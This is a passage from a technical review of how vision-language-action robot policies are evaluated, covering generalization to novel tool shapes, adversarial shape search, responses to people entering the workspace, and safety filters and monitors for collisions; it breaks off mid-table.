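Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MimicFunc*, avoid a learned policy for the tool's movement and calculate it instead. Their system watches one video of a person using a tool and finds three points on it: where the hand grips, where the tool does its work, and its centre. It locates the corresponding points on a new tool and looks for a movement that minimises

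$$\sum_t \left( \lVert q_t - p_t \rVert^2 + \theta_t^2 \right),$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the positions of the old and new working points at time $t$, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two tools' orientations, as defined by their three points. The robot then works out the wrist path from the tool's path. This solves the problem of the longer hook directly, provided that the system has found the right points.

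Tang and colleagues tested MimicFunc on a real robot with five functions: pouring, cutting, scooping, brushing and pounding. For each function, they tested one tool in new positions and four new tools, with ten trials per tool. MimicFunc succeeded in 79.5% of trials with new tools. They also tested three other methods for matching parts between objects, and the best, DINOBot, succeeded in 57.5%. When only the positions changed, every method exceeded 70%. All the methods used the same low-level control, so the gap reflects how well they matched the parts. None of these methods was a VLA model, and although their scores are much higher than those in A²-VLA, they come from different tasks and robots.

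GeT-USE, a 2025 project by Wu, de La Sayette and colleagues, is about how two-armed mobile robots can choose a tool. According to Zhou, Huang and colleagues, it uses simulation to discover which tool shapes work, so that a robot can select a suitable one. A robot that selects the best hook may still misjudge where the hook's tip is.

"Tool" can also mean software. In *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluate VLA models with software tools that brighten a dark image, estimate depth or turn the camera, so their results don't measure how well a robot handles an unfamiliar physical tool. Their system, ART, builds on π0-Fast and succeeded in 75% of altered LIBERO tasks, compared with 39% for π0-Fast. Much of that gain seems to come from extra training, since π0-Fast averaged about 66% after training on the same amount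 of data without tool calls. On a real humanoid robot, ART's reported average was 62%, compared with 43% for π0-Fast, although ART's three component scores average 65%.

### The closest evidence from simulation

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) includes a suite that tests whether a policy grasps objects in a suitable place. After fine-tuning on the paper's demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 78.7% of episodes when the objects were in their usual poses, 59.3% when their positions varied, and 35.3% when their orientations were unfamiliar.

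The drop of 43 points overstates the effect of orientation. Nearly half of it had already appeared when only positions varied, a condition that the training data included. Each level also has its own five tasks, so the levels differ in more than object poses. OpenVLA-OFT did better with varied positions (79.3%) than with the usual ones (50.0%), then fell to 1.3% with unfamiliar orientations.

This suite is relevant to tools because the robot has to turn its wrist in a new way, as it would with a bent hook. But it still handles objects with the same gripper, so a policy could learn to grasp a mug in any orientation without having to account for 4 cm of extra metal beyond its fingers.

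Unseen objects caused much less trouble in the suite where the robot has to avoid obstacles on a table. π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of episodes in the original scenes and 56.7% with unseen objects, while its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 3.3%. The 1.3-point drop in success is too small to distinguish from chance. The robot only has to steer round these objects, which it can do without knowing what they are for or which end to use.

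Other simulated benchmarks from 2026 leave the same gap. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which has 28 tasks and two types of robot, includes an evaluation of π0.5, but it tests generalization broadly and is not built around tools. *SimToolReal* (2026) introduces DexToolBench, a set of everyday tool-use tasks in simulation and on a real robot, but it was designed for a policy trained by reinforcement learning that uses a many-fingered hand to move a tool through a series of target poses.

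FuncBridge holds out tools by shape in simulation, but it has no VLA model. A²-VLA has one, but its simulated tests replay adapted demonstrations instead of running the policy. No simulated benchmark published in 2026 appears to test a VLA policy on tools held out by shape.

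## How do you build a group of novel tool scenarios?

To test a VLA policy on tools whose shapes were held out of training, an experimenter will probably have to build the tools. This takes more care than building a group of camera scenarios. Moving a camera doesn't change the physics of the task, but lengthening a hook also changes its weight, its balance and where the robot can reach with it. The experimenter has to separate these side effects from the effect of shape, and show that each new tool can do the job.

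### Turning shape into numbers

Suppose the gripper holds a hook with a straight shaft of length $L$. The shaft may bend sideways by an angle $\beta$ where it leaves the hand, and a 4 cm tip at its far end points straight down. Measured from the grip, with the first axis pointing forward and the second sideways, the tip is at

$$s = (L\cos\beta,\ L\sin\beta,\ -4\text{ cm}).$$

If a policy holds a hook with values $L'$ and $\beta'$ but repeats the wrist path it learned with $L$ and $\beta$, the tip misses by

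$$e = \sqrt{L^2 + L'^2 - 2LL'\cos(\beta' - \beta)}.$$

Other tools need more parameters:

| Parameter | What a change requires of the robot |
|---|---|
| Shaft length | Holding the wrist further back or forward |
| Bend angle | Turning the wrist or shifting it sideways |
| Width of the working edge | Aiming more or less precisely |
| Curvature of the working edge | Meeting the object at another angle, so that it doesn't slip off |
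| Handle shape | Grasping differently, if the robot picks up the tool itself |
| Position and orientation of the functional region | Following a different wrist path |

The last row can be worked out from the others and the grip, but is worth recording for every tool because it determines the wrist path. A scenario also has to state which region of the tool the robot must use. In the FuncBridge benchmark, Zhou, Wang and colleagues sometimes require the robot to hit with a hammer's head and sometimes with its handle, which changes the correct movement even though the hammer's shape stays the same.

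### Generating a family of tools

Researchers have generated tools from simple parts for years. *Learning Task-Oriented Grasping for Tool Manipulation from Simulated Self-Supervision* (2018) joined two convex pieces into T, L and X shapes and scaled them at random. *SimToolReal* attaches a head 1 to 15 cm long to a handle 5 to 30 cm long. It uses only boxes and rounded cylinders, which keeps the physics simulation fast and stable. If a designer shortens one part of such a tool, the next part may no longer touch it. *RobotSmith* (2025) avoids this with an assembly function, a short program that moves the parts back into contact whenever a size changes.

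*SimToolReal* and the 2018 paper also randomise density. That makes sense for training a robust policy, but a test of shape should keep density fixed.

The useful range of each parameter depends on the task. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to identify which measurable properties of a source tool matter for success, then edits the tool in simulation to find the range over which it still works. An experimenter could use the same procedure to set the limits of a test grid.

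### Source tools and unseen tools

The unseen tools should include some with measurements between those of the source tools and some with measurements outside that range. If the demonstrations use hooks of 14 and 22 cm, an 18 cm hook tests interpolation, while 10 and 26 cm hooks test extrapolation. *Learning Generalizable Tool-use Skills through Trajectory Generation* (2023) trains on one tool per task, so it has no range within which to test interpolation.

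New combinations of familiar values are worth testing separately. For example, a policy could train on a short straight hook, a short bent one and a long straight one, and then be tested on a long bent one. SmolVLA's performance collapsed when familiar objects appeared in familiar places but in new pairings, which is a good reason to try this.

What the policy has seen the tool do also matters. In *Task Parameter Extrapolation via Learning Inverse Tasks from Forward Demonstrations* (2026), a real robot succeeded in pulling a cube in 7 of 10 trials with a tilted stick and 7 of 10 with a hook. Both tools were new to the pulling task, but the robot had apparently seen demonstrations of pushing with them.

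Results should be listed for each tool, because a middling average can hide failure on some tools and success on others. Zhou, Huang and colleagues varied the number of source tools from which their A²-VLA agent worked out how to hook a ring. In simulation, with one source tool, average success on unseen tools was 56.2%, but it ranged from 0% to 100% across tools. With five, the average was 81.3% and the range was only 78.7% to 86.4%.

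### Can the tool do the job?

A failure should count against the policy only if some movement could have completed the task with the tool provided. Whether such a movement exists depends on the starting state as well as the tool. *Learning to Design and Use Tools for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) tested four 3D-printed tools on 12 starting positions of a cube. The most versatile tool failed at two of these positions, and another tool succeeded at both.

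A²-VLA contains a procedure that can serve as a solvability check. Its agent starts from a trajectory that completes the task with a source tool in simulation, and retargets it, which means finding joint angles that take the new tool's functional region along the same path. If $\mathbf{q}'_t$ stands for the new joint angles at step $t$, and $\mathbf{Q}'$ for the whole new trajectory, the agent looks for

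$$\mathbf{Q}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{Q}'} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\big(\mathbf{f}^{\text{tgt}}(\mathbf{q}'_t),\, \mathbf{f}^{\text{src}}_t\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\mathbf{Q}').$$

Here $\mathbf{f}^{\text{src}}_t$ gives the position and direction of the source tool's functional region at step $t$, and $\mathbf{f}^{\text{tgt}}(\mathbf{q}'_t)$ gives the same for the new tool. The first term penalises differences between the two, and the second penalises jerky movement. The search only considers trajectories that the arm can follow without collisions.

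Zhou, Huang and colleagues don't give formulas for the two terms, but a similar solver in *Constraint-Preserving Data Generation for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Lin, Ragunath and colleagues, 2025) shows what they can look like. It minimises the squared distance between each marked point on the held object and that point's target position, plus a multiple of $\lVert \mathbf{q}_t - \mathbf{q}_{t-1}\rVert^2$, which discourages large jumps between steps.

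The simulator then carries out the retargeted movement. With unseen tools, A²-VLA succeeded in 81.3% of ring episodes, 93.8% of sand episodes and 83.3% of plate episodes, for a mean of 86.1%. The mean was 37.8% when GPT-6 Astra predicted the functional region directly, without the agent's tools and experiments. The same retargeting program produced the movements in both cases, so the gap comes from how well each method located and described the region, not from arm control. The agent's first guesses, before any refinement in simulation, already gave a mean of 62.1%. They accounted for about half of the gap, probably because of the skills the agent had developed on the source tools.

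When a program generates the tools, it also specifies where each tool's functional region is, such as the tip of a hook. The experimenter can give that position to the solver and run the solver from every starting state. If the solver completes the task from 40 of 50 states and the policy completes it from 20 of those 40, the policy achieves 50% of what is known to be attainable. It remains unknown whether the task can be completed from the other ten states.

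They are unresolved because a solver's failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Lin and colleagues' method produced a successful demonstration in only 62% of attempts with new object shapes, and some of the failed attempts may have needed only a different grasp or approach. Zhou, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that retargeting cannot solve every case of transfer, presumably including those where the new tool needs a different kind of motion. A second solver can settle some of the unresolved cases. For FuncBridge, planners that try many movements in the simulator produced 30 demonstrations for each combination of tool, function and setting, including combinations with tools that the policies never trained on.

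Solvers like these read exact positions from the simulator, so they show that a suitable movement exists but not that a policy could find it from camera images. Success by a policy trained on the new shapes is better evidence that it could. Lin and colleagues trained ordinary image-based policies, not VLA models, on demonstrations with and without varied shapes. Success on varied shapes was 73% with the variation and 45% without it, so the images allowed a higher success rate than 45%. However, training with the variation lowered success on the original shapes from 88% to 72%.

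### When the physics is at fault

A simulator usually draws an object with one mesh but calculates contact using a simpler one made of convex pieces, which have no hollows. If the software wraps a whole hook in one convex piece, that piece also fills the gap between shaft and tip. The hook looks normal in the camera image, but a ring cannot slide onto it. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a program called CoACD to divide its shapes into many convex pieces, which largely avoids the problem. An easy test is to lower a ring over the hook's tip with no robot in the scene and check whether it stops in mid-air, which would mean the contact mesh is wrong.

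Longer tools are also heavier. A uniform shaft of 26 cm weighs 1.9 times as much as one of 14 cm and puts 3.4 times the torque on the wrist, because its centre of mass is also further out. Simulators let the experimenter set mass and balance separately from shape, so every hook in the group can have the same values. A control scenario gives the 14 cm hook the mass and balance of the 26 cm one. If the success rate falls in that scenario, the weight causes failures even without the extra length.

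All the tools should also have the same friction coefficient, and a source tool should be retested at a lower and a higher value. Otherwise, a ring that slides off a bent hook because of low friction might be mistaken for an aiming error.

A slipping grasp is harder to deal with, because a longer tool is also easier to twist out of the fingers. FuncBridge's comparison policies sometimes dropped the tool. The cleanest solution is to fix the tool rigidly to the gripper for the main group and repeat a few scenarios with an ordinary grasp. If the robot succeeds with the fixed tool and fails with the gripped one, the grasp caused the failure. The solver's results apply only to the fixed version, since retargeting assumes the tool doesn't move in the gripper.

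### Searching for shapes that cause failure

A grid contains only shapes that somebody thought of. Goel and colleagues instead use a program to search for shapes on which a policy fails, a practice known as red-teaming. The program moves a few points on an object's surface and bends the rest of the mesh smoothly to follow. It runs the policy on a batch of these deformed objects in simulation, keeps the shapes on which the policy succeeds least often, alters them slightly, and repeats. It does not need access to the policy's internals. The experimenter can limit the average distance the points move.

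The worst shape found for each of 22 household objects reduced a grasp-prediction system's success by an average of 76.3% relative to the original object. When movement of the points was limited, the reduction was still 58.3%. The team then 3D-printed two deformed USB plugs. A real robot inserted the normal plug in 90% of trials, but the deformed plugs in only 22.5% and 55%. After further training on the deformed shapes in simulation, it reached 90% and 82.5%, so both plugs were usable.

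None of these policies was a VLA model. Plug insertion comes closest to tool use, because the task depends on the far end of an object the robot is holding. But that controller used state readings instead of images, so it had no visual information about the change in the plug.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for failures of VLA models by varying 25 numbers that control object positions, camera, lighting and colours, but not tool shapes. To avoid impossible scenes, they give a scene the lowest score if the policy fails all four attempts. This avoids the need for a separate solver, but it also discards solvable scenes that always defeat the policy, which a tester would most want to know about. For a search over tool shapes, it would be better to reject candidates that an independent solver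 fails to solve, and set them aside for a second look.

Success rates on scenes found by a search don't estimate a model's average performance. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of episodes on the ordinary LIBERO-Spatial tasks. It succeeded in 77.4% on scenes found by random variation, 55.0% on scenes found by a search for failures, and 38.0% on scenes found by a search for failures that differ from one another. For π0-Fast, the rates on the same three kinds of scene were 29.2%, 27.9% and 54.8%, so the last search gave the lowest of the three rates for π0.5 but the highest for π0-Fast. Even the rate on the random set isn't an average, because that set contains only scenes that the model had both solved and failed within four attempts.

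Chance exaggerates the worst case further. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time with every one of 200 hooks, and the search tries each hook four times. The policy will succeed at most once with about five of the hooks by chance, and the search will wrongly flag their shapes as dangerous. The experimenter should therefore retest whatever the search finds, using new random seeds and many more episodes.

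Calculating an average requires a distribution of tools fixed in advance, such as the hooks a workshop owns. A search is useful for finding out whether any tool shape makes the robot fail, though Goel and colleagues note that it doesn't explain the failure. If the robot fails again when the shape is retested, that shape can become the end point of a new scenario group, which changes one parameter at a time from the source tool to the failing one.

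### One complete group

Suppose a block with a flat ring on top stands under a low shelf. The gripper doesn't fit under the shelf, so the robot has to reach in with a hook, lower the tip into the ring and pull the block over a line. The ring's opening is 3 cm wide, so a thin tip can miss the center by up to about 1.5 cm. A task with more tolerance, such as dragging a cup, would hide errors, because a hook that landed 4 cm too far back would still catch the cup.

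The group combines five lengths with four bend angles to make 20 hooks. Four of these, the source hooks, have demonstrations. All 20 have the same colour, mass, balance and friction, and the simulator fixes each one rigidly to the gripper. The instruction and the 50 starting states also stay the same. The table shows how many centimetres the tip would miss by if a policy repeated the wrist path of the most similar source hook.

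| Bend | 10 cm | 14 cm | 18 cm | 22 cm | 26 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | source | 4.0 | source | 4.0 |
| 15° | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 30° | 4.0 | source | 4.0 | source | 4.0 |
| 45° | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 |

The new straight hooks are 10, 18 and 26 cm long so that each is 4 cm from the nearest source length. The 18 cm hook lies between the source lengths, and the other two lie outside them. If the policy does better at 18 cm, the reason can't be that this hook is closer in length to a source hook.

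Three further tools act as controls:

- **Recoloured source hook:** the straight 14 cm hook in red.
- **Spatula with a peg:** a broad wooden spatula with a peg under its end. The peg is exactly where the 14 cm hook has its tip, so the correct wrist path is the same.
- **Ball-tipped hook:** a 14 cm hook whose tip ends in a 4 cm ball, which cannot enter the ring.

The solver runs first. It may find, for instance, that the 10 cm hook reaches the ring in only 30 of the 50 starting states because the block is too far under the shelf in the other 20. The policy's score with that hook then includes only those 30 states.

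| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Failure with the source hooks | The policy has not learned the task, so its failures with new shapes reveal little |
| Success with the source hooks, failure with the red one | The tool's colour matters to the policy |
| Success with the red hook, failure with the spatula | The policy knows the movement but is confused by the unfamiliar outline |
| Success with the red hook and the spatula, equal failure at 10, 18 and 26 cm | The policy repeats a source hook's wrist path |
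| Success at 18 cm and 15°, failure at 10 cm, 26 cm and 45° | The policy interpolates between source hooks but can't go beyond them |
| Success at new lengths, failure at new bend angles | The policy corrects its reach forwards and back but not sideways |
| Any success with the ball-tipped hook | The success rule or a collision mesh is wrong |

You can confirm the fourth row by checking where the tip first comes down. With an 18 cm hook, the tip should land 4 cm too far if the policy is repeating the path for a 14 cm hook, and 4 cm short if it is repeating the path for a 22 cm hook.

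A policy can succeed with an unseen tool while ignoring it. For example, the correct wrist position for a straight 18 cm hook is exactly halfway between those for the straight 14 and 22 cm source hooks. A policy that always makes the average movement would therefore succeed with the unseen 18 cm hook and miss by 4 cm with both source hooks. If a policy does better with a new tool than with the ones it trained on, it has probably not learned to take the tool's length into account.

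## Does a policy respond to a person entering its workspace?

A robot should keep working when somebody walks past the table, but if it carries on in exactly the same way when that person reaches across the table, it may hit them. Task success alone doesn't show whether a policy responds to people when it needs to or never responds to them.

The evidence on VLA models is indirect. Researchers have tested them beside people who kept clear of the workspace, near simulated hands whose movements resembled those in training, and near moving household objects. None of these experiments isolated the effect of an unfamiliar approach path, meaning the direction, height, speed, timing and end point of a person's movement into the workspace.

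### People who stay clear of the workspace

Su, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT and π0 to control a soft robot arm. For comparison, they also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT to control a rigid arm, the UR5. The robots put food on a plate, and the soft arm also fed marshmallows to a person. In some additional runs, people moved freely about the scene while the robots worked. Su and colleagues found that this made no difference as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, and concluded that VLA models are strongly robust to human presence. They don't report the number of trials.

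While the workspace is clear, the correct movement is the same whether or not a person is in the room. The result therefore suggests that people in the background did not distract the policies. But a policy that had learned to disregard everything except the food and the plate would pass the same test, and would keep moving when a hand came between the gripper and the orange. Only a test with somebody inside the workspace could distinguish such a policy from one that responds to people who enter it. Su and colleagues also cropped the camera images before passing them to the policy, so people at the edge of the scene may not always have been visible.

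Another of their experiments is ambiguous in a similar way. During feeding trials of two to three minutes, a person twice stopped the soft arm or pushed it aside for about five seconds. Each time, the arm returned to its path, and it finished the task. This persistence is convenient in an arm that weighs 5 kg and bends when pushed, but the same behavior from a policy would be dangerous in a rigid industrial arm that forced its way back against somebody's hand.

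The person in the feeding task stayed in roughly the same place in all 20 demonstrations, so the policies had little chance to learn about people who approach from elsewhere. The policies also depended heavily on familiar positions. When the experimenters put the food 10 cm outside the area used in training, the robot failed every time.

### Simulated hands in LIBERO-Safety

In LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues made robots work close to human proxies, which are simulated hands, arms or bodies that stand in for people. One suite tests interaction, so the robot carries out its task in a space shared with the proxy. In the other, the robot has to avoid a hand that is holding an object in mid-air. Each suite has three levels of five tasks:

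| Level | Interaction suite | Hand-avoidance suite | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary shared tasks | A still hand holds a familiar object | Yes |
| 1 | The human proxy and the target objects shift position | The hand and its object keep moving | Yes |
| 2 | The instructions are reworded | The hand has a new posture and holds a new object | No |

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLA models on demonstrations from Levels 0 and 1. They ran each test task ten times with each of three random seeds, for 150 episodes per model and level. Any violation of a safety rule, such as a forbidden contact or too much gripper force, ended the episode as a failure. The success rates are therefore also safe-success rates, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a violation. The table gives them in percent for Levels 0, 1 and 2.

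| Model | Interaction | Hand avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0, 22.0, 0.7 | 0.0, 20.7, 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0, 80.0, 68.7 | 61.3, 50.7, 42.7 |
| π0 | 26.0, 30.0, 20.7 | 3.3, 4.7, 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 84.7, 88.7, 83.3 | 55.3, 58.7, 51.3 |
| UniVLA | 46.7, 44.0, 22.0 | 18.0, 30.0, 19.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | 81.3, 83.3, 59.3 | 44.7, 53.3, 46.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 69.3, 80.7, 68.0 | 50.7, 52.0, 49.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7, 85.3, 73.3 | 50.7, 54.7, 50.0 |

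Level 2 is the only level outside the training data, and it does not test new approach paths. In the interaction suite, it changes only the wording of the instruction. In the hand-avoidance suite, it changes the hand's posture and the object the hand is holding. Moving hands appear in Level 1, which is included in the training data. π0.5's score of 51.3% therefore reflects how well it handles unfamiliar postures and held objects, not how it would respond to a hand approaching from an unfamiliar direction.

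The movements are also simple. A hand either slides back and forth along a straight line or circles a fixed point at constant speed. Because this motion is continuous, the hand is apparently in the scene from the first image and never enters partway through. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones.

In the hand-avoidance suite, seven of the eight models did better with moving hands than with still ones. Movement is unlikely to make a hand easier to avoid, so the difference probably comes from the tasks, which differ between levels. OpenVLA scored 0.0%, 20.7% and 0.0% across the three levels, about what it would score if it had mastered one of the five Level 1 tasks and nothing else. The tasks also differ between levels in the suite with obstacles on the table, where OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 65.3% with still obstacles to 41.3%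 with moving ones, while π0.5's rose from 58.0% to 62.7%. Measuring the effect of movement would require running the same tasks with the hand still and with it moving.

At Level 2 of the hand-avoidance suite, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of episodes and failed without a collision in another 38.7%. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth, ran out of time or ended up in positions from which they could not continue. A motion planner that received exact positions from the simulator never collided and completed 87.0% of episodes, so most of the tasks had a safe solution. A low collision rate is less reassuring when a policy often stalls, because a stalled robot may never get near the hand.

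π0.5's collision rate was 12.7% when trained on 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% when trained on 500, a difference of about four episodes in 150, which could be chance. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%.

### What the policy does without such training

Most teams that fine-tune a VLA model don't record demonstrations with hands in the way. Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on demonstrations without obstacles, then tested them in safety-critical scenes. π0.5 collided in 60.3% of episodes and succeeded in 18.7%, while OpenVLA-OFT collided in 64.0% and succeeded in 10.7%. They don't specify which suite these figures come from, so the 60.3% can't be compared directly with the 10.0% above. Still, the wide gap suggests that the models learn to avoid obstacles mostly by training on them, and that neither had much ability to do so before that training.

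Training on obstacles could teach a policy to make a detour every time. To check this, Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from the tabletop scenes, a situation absent from π0.5's training data. The policy moved straight to the target, so its path evidently depended on what was in the image. This is encouraging evidence that a VLA policy can learn to respond to its surroundings, but the check covers only the tabletop suite, and Cui and colleagues illustrate the result without giving a success rate.

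### Towards the danger or away from it?

A policy might fail to avoid a danger because nothing inside the network distinguishes a dangerous scene from a calm one, or because the network does distinguish them but this has little effect on the robot's movements. In *Beyond Behaviour* (October 2026), Vo and Phung looked for evidence of both. They used 1,506 computer-generated videos in which a household robot causes harm, for instance by dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. They gave single frames to three VLA models (VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA), always with the instruction "complete the household task".

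For the first part, they recorded the numbers inside each network and measured how much they changed from one sampled frame to the next. If $\delta_j$ is the rate of change of the $j$-th number, their score is, apart from a small stabilising term,

$$Q = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(\delta_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate in calm frames, before any harm is visible. A high $Q$ means that the network's state is changing in an unusual way.

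$Q$ rose in the parts of the network that process images and language as the harm approached, and peaked when the harm became visible. It changed less in the part that produces actions. But a falling mug also creates a lot of motion in the image. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of motion and visual change, the difference shrank to about a third of its original size, so much of the signal may be a response to motion rather than danger. GR00T N1.7 was a partial exception, because $Q$ stayed unusually high in its language layers after the harm occurred, even with controls for timing, visual change and type of danger.

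The second part concerns the robot's movement. Vo and Phung estimated the positions of the gripper and the danger from each image and rebuilt them in a simplified simulation. They then calculated

$$R = \frac{\lVert p_0 - q\rVert - \lVert p_{\text{end}} - q\rVert}{\lVert p_{\text{end}} - p_0\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the position of the danger, $p_0$ the gripper's starting position and $p_{\text{end}}$ its position after the first predicted action. For two of the models, the simulator held that action for 0.4 seconds; X-VLA predicts a target position directly. $R$ is 1 if the gripper moves straight towards the danger and −1 if it moves straight away. Vo and Phung count values above 0.5 as movement towards the danger and values below −0.5 as movement away. A short step in a random direction would fall into these two groups about a quarter of the time each.

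On the larger set of videos, all three models moved mostly towards the danger. On the smaller set, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA did the same, while X-VLA moved towards it, away from it and sideways about equally often.

Vo and Phung acknowledge that they did not compare these actions with actions from calm frames, so we cannot conclude from the experiment that the models ignore danger. The checkpoints came from LIBERO, where the arm usually starts an episode by reaching for something on the table. A policy that reached forwards and down whatever the image showed would also appear to move towards many of the dangers. A simple control would be to edit the danger out of the frame and check whether the predicted action changes.

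The results also contain little evidence about people. Vo and Phung kept only frames in which they could locate the gripper and reproduce its distance from the danger without adjustments. This filter left 815 of 2,157 frames from the larger set and 166 of 399 from the smaller one, and removed most frames in the "human" category. The models also received one frame at a time, with no further images after the first action, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would change course as a person came closer.

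### Can a vision-language model judge an approaching collision?

If the policy can't be relied on to avoid people, a separate monitor could watch the camera feeds and stop the robot. A general vision-language model is an obvious candidate because it can recognise people in almost any setting. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this idea in May with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. These models, none of which is a VLA policy, only answered questions about short clips and did not control a robot.

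The clips come from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot follows a walking person or rearranges objects in a shared room. Each clip shows three moments from one or more cameras. In the first task, the model has to classify the robot as currently safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it has to predict whether either kind of contact is about to happen. The simulator supplies the correct answers. Some clips are near misses, in which the person is within 1.5 metres of the robot but no contact follows.

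The table shows results, in percent, with colour images from all four cameras. Macro-F1 is the average of three scores, one for each possible answer. Each score combines the share of that answer's cases the model finds with how often the model is correct when it gives that answer. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| | Current state, Macro-F1 | Early warning, Macro-F1 | False alarms on near misses |
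|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0 |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2 |

Other kinds of input didn't help much. The best early-warning score was 51.2%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth images. An overhead map of the scene cut false alarms to between 6% and 34% but made the models much worse at recognising contact that had already happened. Averaged over models and inputs, the models recognised 57% of imminent collisions with people and 34% of those with surroundings such as furniture and walls.

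The human expert's scores show that the images contain more information than the models used. But these scores come from one person, and even this expert often missed light contact between the robot and the furniture.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking around a mobile robot. The recordings contain no collisions, so the model had to say whether each situation was safe or a person and the robot were dangerously close, with the boundary at one metre. It was right in 52% of clips when asked about the present and 66% when asked about the near future. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24 and 0.44). Artificial-looking images are therefore probably not the only cause of its errors in the simulator.

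Newer models may do better, but a monitor also has to be fast. The clips of imminent collisions with a person end between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact, which leaves little time to analyse the images and stop the robot.

### Filters that correct the movement

A safety filter leaves the policy as it is and changes its movements only when they would bring the robot too close to something. Most filters for VLA models use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Here $h$ can be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle. If the policy proposes the movement $u_{\text{VLA}}$, the filter sends the robot the closest movement $u$ that satisfies

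$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the gap changes and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero when $h$ is zero and grows with $h$. The rule limits how fast the gap may close, and the limit gets stricter as the gap gets smaller.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses $\alpha(h) = 10h$, where $h$ is the gap between the gripper and the obstacle and time is in seconds. The gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 cm, and up to 10 cm per second when it is 1 cm. The gap therefore stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-10t}$, which never reaches zero. Far from the obstacle, the policy's own movements usually satisfy the rule, so the filter does not change them.

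This calculation assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a hand moves towards the gripper at speed $w$ while the gripper moves towards the hand at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -(v + w)$ and the rule becomes

$$v \le 10h - w.$$

For a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second, the right-hand side is zero at a gap of 5 cm, so the gripper has to stop approaching at that distance and back away if the hand comes closer. A filter that treated the hand as stationary would let the gripper approach at 0.5 metres per second at the same distance, so the two would approach each other at 1 metre per second. To protect a person, a filter therefore needs the person's speed as well as their position.

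Hu and colleagues tested their filter, AEGIS, on their own benchmark, SafeLIBERO, which adds household objects to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or directly in the robot's path. Across 1,600 episodes, π0.5 without a filter avoided collisions in only 17.1% but completed the task in 57.8%. Collisions don't end an episode, so a robot can knock over a milk carton and still succeed. With AEGIS, π0.5 avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes. Its task completion also rose, to 67.5%, presumably because fewer toppled objects blocked its way. Unfiltered OpenVLA-OFT did no better than unfiltered π0.5, avoiding collisions in 6.0% to 19.5% of episodes, depending on the suite.

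Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the filter has identified it correctly and enclosed all of it. The filter still failed to prevent a collision in almost a third of episodes, mostly because of perception errors. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle, finds that object in the image, and fits an ellipsoid around it using depth cameras, and any of these steps can go wrong. The filter also protects only against contact with the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

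Avoiding an obstacle can also leave the policy in an unfamiliar position. Hu and colleagues observed the filter lifting the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data. The policy then sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to its task. This may be why success on the long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter, although it rose on the other three suites.

### When the obstacle moves

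A vision-language model is too slow to run at every step the robot takes, so filters that depend on one typically identify the obstacle once, at the start of the episode. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method, KNOWS, which takes part of the information from the policy itself. Attention heads are components of a transformer that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 that concentrates on the object the gripper is about to approach. KNOWS treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle, and tracks the obstacles' positions from one image to the next.

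To test it, Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with π0.5 on its own and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table shows averages over the four suites, in percent.

| | Collisions: near target | Collisions: in path | Collisions: moving | Safe success: near target | Safe success: in path | Safe success: moving |
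|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
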